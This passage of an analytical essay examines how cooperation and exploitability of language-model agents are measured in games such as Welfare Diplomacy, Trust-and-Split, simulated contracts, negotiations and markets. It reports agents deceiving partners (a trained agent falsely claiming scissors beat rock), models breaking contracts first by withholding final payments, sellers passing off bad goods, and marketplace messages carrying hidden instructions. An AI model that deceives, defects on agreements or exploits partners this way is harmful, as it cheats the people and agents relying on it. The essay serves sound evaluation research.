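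Two exploiters conquered more of the map than one but scored lower, because they had to share what they took and the formula counts only the less successful member's gain. For example, if one exploiter gains 5 points a year on its own and a pair gains 4 and 2, the score falls from 5 to 2 although the pair gained 6 in total. In other tests, a lower score for a more capable attack is a warning sign, but here it can happen even with perfect exploiters because both members have to profit. The more successful member's gain would be a better check, because an ideal pair could always match a single exploiter on that measure by having the second member play as the agent does. Neither figure measures how much the victims lost.

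The researchers ran one game for each set of exploiters. Their confidence intervals reflect only the variation between self-play games, which they acknowledge understates the uncertainty. Reporting the highest of five single-game results also introduces selection bias. If the five exploiters were equally good, the highest result would average about 1.2 standard deviations above their true gain. Given these games, the agents were almost certainly exploitable, but the scores are a weak basis for ranking them.

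The exploiter's gains are also hard to compare between models because it plays as a GPT-4 agent in its peaceful stages, whichever model it faces. Against a weaker model, some of its gain may come from playing the game better rather than from attacking. The researchers could have separated the two effects by having a peaceful GPT-4 agent play the whole game in the exploiter's place and subtracting that agent's score from the exploiter's.

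The researchers first instructed language models to exploit the others, but this was much less effective than using the trained policy. Testing with only the instructed models would have made the agents look safer. Even the final exploiter was probably far from a best response. The researchers designed its timing for opponents that disarm, so it was partly adaptive, but its attack policy had learned to win standard Diplomacy without ever training against these agents.

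### Cooperation has no agreed label

Nash welfare and total points are two valid ways to judge an outcome, but they can rank games differently. Suppose that in one game six players average 5.5 points a year and the seventh averages 1, while in another all seven average 4.5. The first game has the higher total, at 34 points against 31.5, but the second has the higher Nash welfare, at 4.5 against 4.3.

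*Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) shows that people can reasonably disagree about which outcome is cooperative, and that agents built on different answers may fail to cooperate at all. This disagreement is the largest difference from image classification, where people sometimes disagree about the label of an altered picture but usually agree on what the original shows.

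In one of their examples, two players each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. Bach gives the higher total, while Stravinsky gives more to the worse-off player. Letting a shared coin toss decide the concert gives average payoffs of 3 and 1.5, which maximises the product of the two players' payoffs. All three solutions are efficient, and each follows from a well-known standard of fairness.

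Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them. In the prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, which have one obvious form of cooperation, the agents usually cooperated with partners from other training runs. In games with several competing forms of cooperation, agents cooperated slightly less when paired with agents trained for the same standard and much less when paired with agents trained for a different one.

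To compare these results without choosing one standard, they score each outcome by the standard that favours it most:

score = max over *w* of [(*w*(outcome) − *w*(failure)) / (*w*(best outcome) − *w*(failure))]

Here *w* is a standard, such as the total payoff or the smaller of the two payoffs. Agreeing on Bach scores 5/5 = 1 by total payoff, and agreeing on Stravinsky scores 2/2 = 1 by the smaller payoff. Choosing different concerts scores 0. The score therefore penalises failing to agree without penalising either agreement.

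The result depends on the list of standards. The shared coin toss scores 4.5/5 = 0.9 with these two, but would score 1 if the list included the product of the payoffs. Adding a standard can never lower the maximum, so with a long enough list almost any behavior could score well. Stastny and colleagues guard against this by considering only standards that treat the players impartially and choose efficient outcomes. In their example, the players could get 15 and 10, or 1 and 11, and no impartial standard ranks the second outcome higher. Even with this restriction, the maximum alone doesn't show which standard an agent satisfied, so a report should also give the result under each one.

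They also built agents that accept more than one standard. Each agent starts with one and chooses again if its partner seems to be following another that it accepts. It punishes the partner only if the partner's behaviour fits none of its standards. The table shows scores in a version of the Coin Game where the players can collect some coins only together, and those coins benefit one player more than the other. The "equality" standard subtracts a penalty for unequal payoffs from the total.

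| One player accepts | Other player accepts total payoff | Other player accepts equality | Other player accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total payoff | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

Two agents with different standards score either 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which player has which standard. This is probably because the player who benefits less from the shared coins sometimes takes extra coins if it follows the equality standard, and a partner whose standard counts only the total treats this as defection and punishes it. If the standards are swapped, the disadvantaged player takes no extra coins, so its partner has nothing to punish. In the pairing that scores 0.12, making one player flexible raises the score to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player is flexible. An evaluator therefore has to test agents in both roles.

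Even when everyone agrees on the standard, the same moves can be cooperative in one game and wasteful in another. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studies language models in a game in which six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays 4, 2 or 0 units into a common fund. If the fund falls short of 120 units, everyone loses their savings with probability *p*. The paper points out that success in self-play can't show whether an agent is responding to the risk or following a fixed rule.

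For example, six copies of an agent that always pays 2 reach the target of 120 exactly and keep 20 units each, whatever *p* is. If *p* is 90%, this is much better than paying nothing, which would leave each player with 4 on average. If *p* is 10%, paying nothing would leave each with 36 on average, so the copies are wasting their money. At 90%, the agent also has an exploitability of zero, although it never punishes anyone, because a partner that stopped paying would put its own savings at risk.

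### When low exploitability is the wrong aim

An agent that always chooses Bach gets a perfect result with a copy of itself. The best response to it is also to choose Bach, so an exploiter gains nothing by playing differently. The same is true of an agent that always chooses Stravinsky. But when these two agents play each other, both get nothing in every round. If a report measured cooperation only in self-play, both agents would get perfect scores for cooperation and for resistance to exploitation.

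A flexible agent avoids this failure but gives a stubborn partner an advantage. Suppose two flexible agents settle on each concert half the time, so the first averages 3 and the second 1.5. If a player that insists on Bach replaces the first, it gets 4, a gain of 1 point, and the remaining flexible agent gets 1, a loss of half a point, ignoring any early rounds in which they choose differently. The flexible agent could remove the exploiter's gain by refusing to give way, but it would then earn 0 instead of 1.

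Stastny and colleagues argue that this tradeoff is general. If each agent follows the standard that favours it, and each standard produces an equilibrium when both players follow it, then neither agent can earn more than it would if both followed the other's standard. That payoff is already the most it could earn against the other's strategy. In the concert game, the limits are 2 for the first player and 1 for the second. An agent that reaches better outcomes with such partners can no longer be in equilibrium with its own copy, so another agent can exploit it.

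Agents that punish defection can do much worse than these limits. The paper proves that in some repeated games, two agents with different standards can each mistake the other for a defector and punish it permanently. In the concert game, the first player would punish by choosing Bach and the second by choosing Stravinsky, which would leave both with nothing.

The Foundation's argument still holds for an agent that cooperates with anyone, but developers should not necessarily reduce exploitability to zero. When partners may have different ideas of fairness, accepting some exploitability can be reasonable if it helps the agent reach agreements. A test of cooperativeness should therefore include partners with other standards, to measure what the agent gains by being flexible.

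### Opponents trained against language models

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* comes closest to the tests used in Go and poker, because it trains new opponents against frozen agents. In one of its games, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins in each round. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. Each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players exchange a message and then propose how many coins to take. If they ask for more than ten in total, each gets a share in proportion to its request. Both do best in the long run by being honest about their hands and giving all the coins to whoever values them more.

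The researchers trained three kinds of agent from the same small model, Qwen-2.5-7B. "Greedy" agents learned to maximise their own payoff, and "total-payoff" agents learned to maximise the agents' combined payoff. The third kind used Advantage Alignment, a method that accounts for how an agent's choices affect its partner and tends to produce behaviour like tit-for-tat. The last two columns are calculated from the reported averages.

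| Agent | Average with its own kind | Average against greedy agents | Greedy partner's average | Greedy partner's gain | Agent's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total-payoff | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 | 0.7 | 32.4 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 | −11.6 | 15.4 |
| Greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 0 | 0 |

A greedy partner takes almost two-thirds of the total-payoff agent's earnings but gains less than a point itself, because most of the coins it takes are worth 10 to the agent and only 1 to the partner. Even an exploiter that got every coin in every round would average only 55, a gain of about 5, while leaving the agent with nothing. Reporting only the exploiter's gain would make this agent look nearly as safe as the greedy agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, the agent's loss was 1.5 times the exploiter's gain for the best exploiters, but with the greedy partner here it is more than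 40 times the gain.

The researchers then trained a Qwen agent against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen agent began to earn more at the larger model's expense. For example, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that it should therefore get the coins, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim. A fixed partner that only demanded all the coins would not have revealed this weakness. The Qwen agent's payoff also rose when it trained against GPT-5 nano, though the researchers ran that experiment only once.

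The same kind of exploiter learned to cooperate when trained against the Advantage Alignment agents. This is better evidence of robustness than a single failed attack, because an exploiter trained the same way had already succeeded against another agent. But the exploiter was a small model, and a stronger one might find a weakness it missed.

Averages across training runs can also mislead. The paper reports that two of its eight Advantage Alignment runs ended in greedy play, and an exploiter gains little from a greedy agent. The average of 41.6 in the table has a standard deviation of 8.5, which is about what six runs near 46 and two near 27.5 would produce. If the runs did split this way, no agent behaved like the average. Someone who plans to use one of these agents needs that agent's own cooperation and exploitation measurements.

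The Advantage Alignment agents also exploited total-payoff partners, averaging 44.9 to their partners' 37.1. This would appear only in the separate column for exploiting others.

### Contracts and late defection

A written contract provides something closer to a label for cooperation, because both sides have agreed on what each should do. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language*, Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) tested three recent models as customers and suppliers in a simulated catering business. Each contract ran for eleven weeks, with alternating payments and deliveries. Some versions included random price changes, spoilage and lost deliveries.

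The models' partners followed fixed rules. A "conditional complier" keeps to the contract until the other side breaks it. An "exploiter" plays the best response to a partner who always keeps to the contract, which in this simulation means never paying as a customer or never delivering as a supplier. The table shows the models' average results as suppliers over 180 contracts.

| Supplier | Profit with conditional complier | Broke the contract first | Profit with exploiter |
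|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.9 | 41.7% | −19.6 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.7 | 16.1% | −11.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.7 | 28.9% | 0.0 |
| Conditional complier | 49.0 | 2.8% | 0.0 |

Sajja and colleagues conclude that the models often break contracts with cooperative partners but are fairly robust to exploitation. Their results support the first conclusion better than the second, because the exploiter never adapts to the model it faces and reveals itself in the first exchange. A partner that kept to the contract for ten weeks and then stopped could gain much more from a cautious agent.

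The models used this strategy too. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract first in 90% of games with a conditional complier, usually by withholding the last payment after all the goods had arrived. The conditional complier resists the study's exploiter perfectly but loses to this tactic. An evaluator could therefore build a better exploiter with little effort by copying the late defections of the models under test.

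The cooperation results also depend on the instructions. The researchers originally told the models only to maximise their payoff. When they prohibited the models from being the first to break the contract, or told them that they would deal with the partner again, defection rates fell to between 2.8% and 13.1%. The models usually earned less as a result. A developer could honestly report very different levels of cooperation for the same model depending on the instructions, so the exact instructions belong next to the score.

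When the models negotiated with each other, about 15% of their contracts left at least one side worse off than it would have been with no deal, so keeping to a contract does not show that the contract was fair.

### Partners that want negotiations to fail

Some partners may want to prevent an agreement. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, placed one such partner in a group of five language-model agents negotiating a series of projects. A deal needs four of the five votes, so the saboteur can block one only if an honest agent also votes against it. It hides its aim behind plausible objections, and its policy stays fixed throughout.

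After each game, the other agents rated how much they trusted each participant and carried the ratings into the next game. They identified the saboteur within a few games, but this did not reliably lead to more agreements. Agreement rates rose by up to 23 percentage points only when the researchers also told the agents how to use their ratings. The GPT-4 agent playing Austria similarly noticed Germany's aggression but disarmed anyway. An agent that can identify a hostile partner may still be harmed by it, so evaluations need to measure how much harm that partner can do.

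Agreement rates are also a poor measure of cooperativeness, because a model that gives away too much can score highest. In the baseline results, GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning reached agreement in 99.5% of games, the highest rate of any model. But its rate of invalid agreements, in which a party accepted less than its own stated minimum, was 67.8%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached agreement in 94.5% of games, and its rate of invalid agreements was only 0.5%.

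### Preset tactics in markets and repeated games

In several other recent studies, researchers chose the exploiting partners' strategies in advance. *SODE* (2026) pairs language models with generous and extortionate strategies and measures how much more the models cooperate with the generous ones. It also measures how far a model's cooperation falls after a partner betrays it. An agent that always cooperates and one that always defects both score zero on the first measure, so that score is useful only alongside the agent's overall cooperation rate.

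In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), language models shop for customers among simulated restaurants and contractors. In some tests, the businesses use fake credentials, psychological persuasion or messages containing hidden instructions. The main score is the value customers receive minus what they pay. Moving money from a business to a customer raises this score even if it creates no value, so the score measures how well the shopping agents serve their customers rather than how well the two sides cooperate.

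Adding up both sides' payoffs has the opposite weakness. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) simulates sellers who can pass off low-quality goods as high-quality ones. A deceived buyer loses $4, but according to the paper, deception transfers value to the seller without creating any. The total is therefore the same as if the seller had honestly sold the same goods at a lower price, so the deception shows only when each side's payoff is reported separately.

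*BazaarBench* (2026) creates its adversary by instructing a language model to extract money from other traders. The instructions name six tactics, such as listing goods the seller doesn't own and pressing buyers to confirm a sale before delivery. The researchers add these instructions to the model's ordinary ones without removing the usual restrictions, so the new instructions conflict with the restrictions. If the adversary earns little, its targets may be hard to exploit, or the model may be following the restrictions.

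*Welfare Diplomacy* gives a reason to be cautious about testing agents against a model that has only been instructed to exploit them, but its comparison used models from 2023, and newer ones may be much better at following such instructions. An evaluator could check by instructing a current model to exploit GPT-OSS-120B in Trust-and-Split, where a trained opponent has already succeeded. If the instructed model gained much less than the trained one, its failure to exploit another agent would be weak evidence that the other agent was safe.
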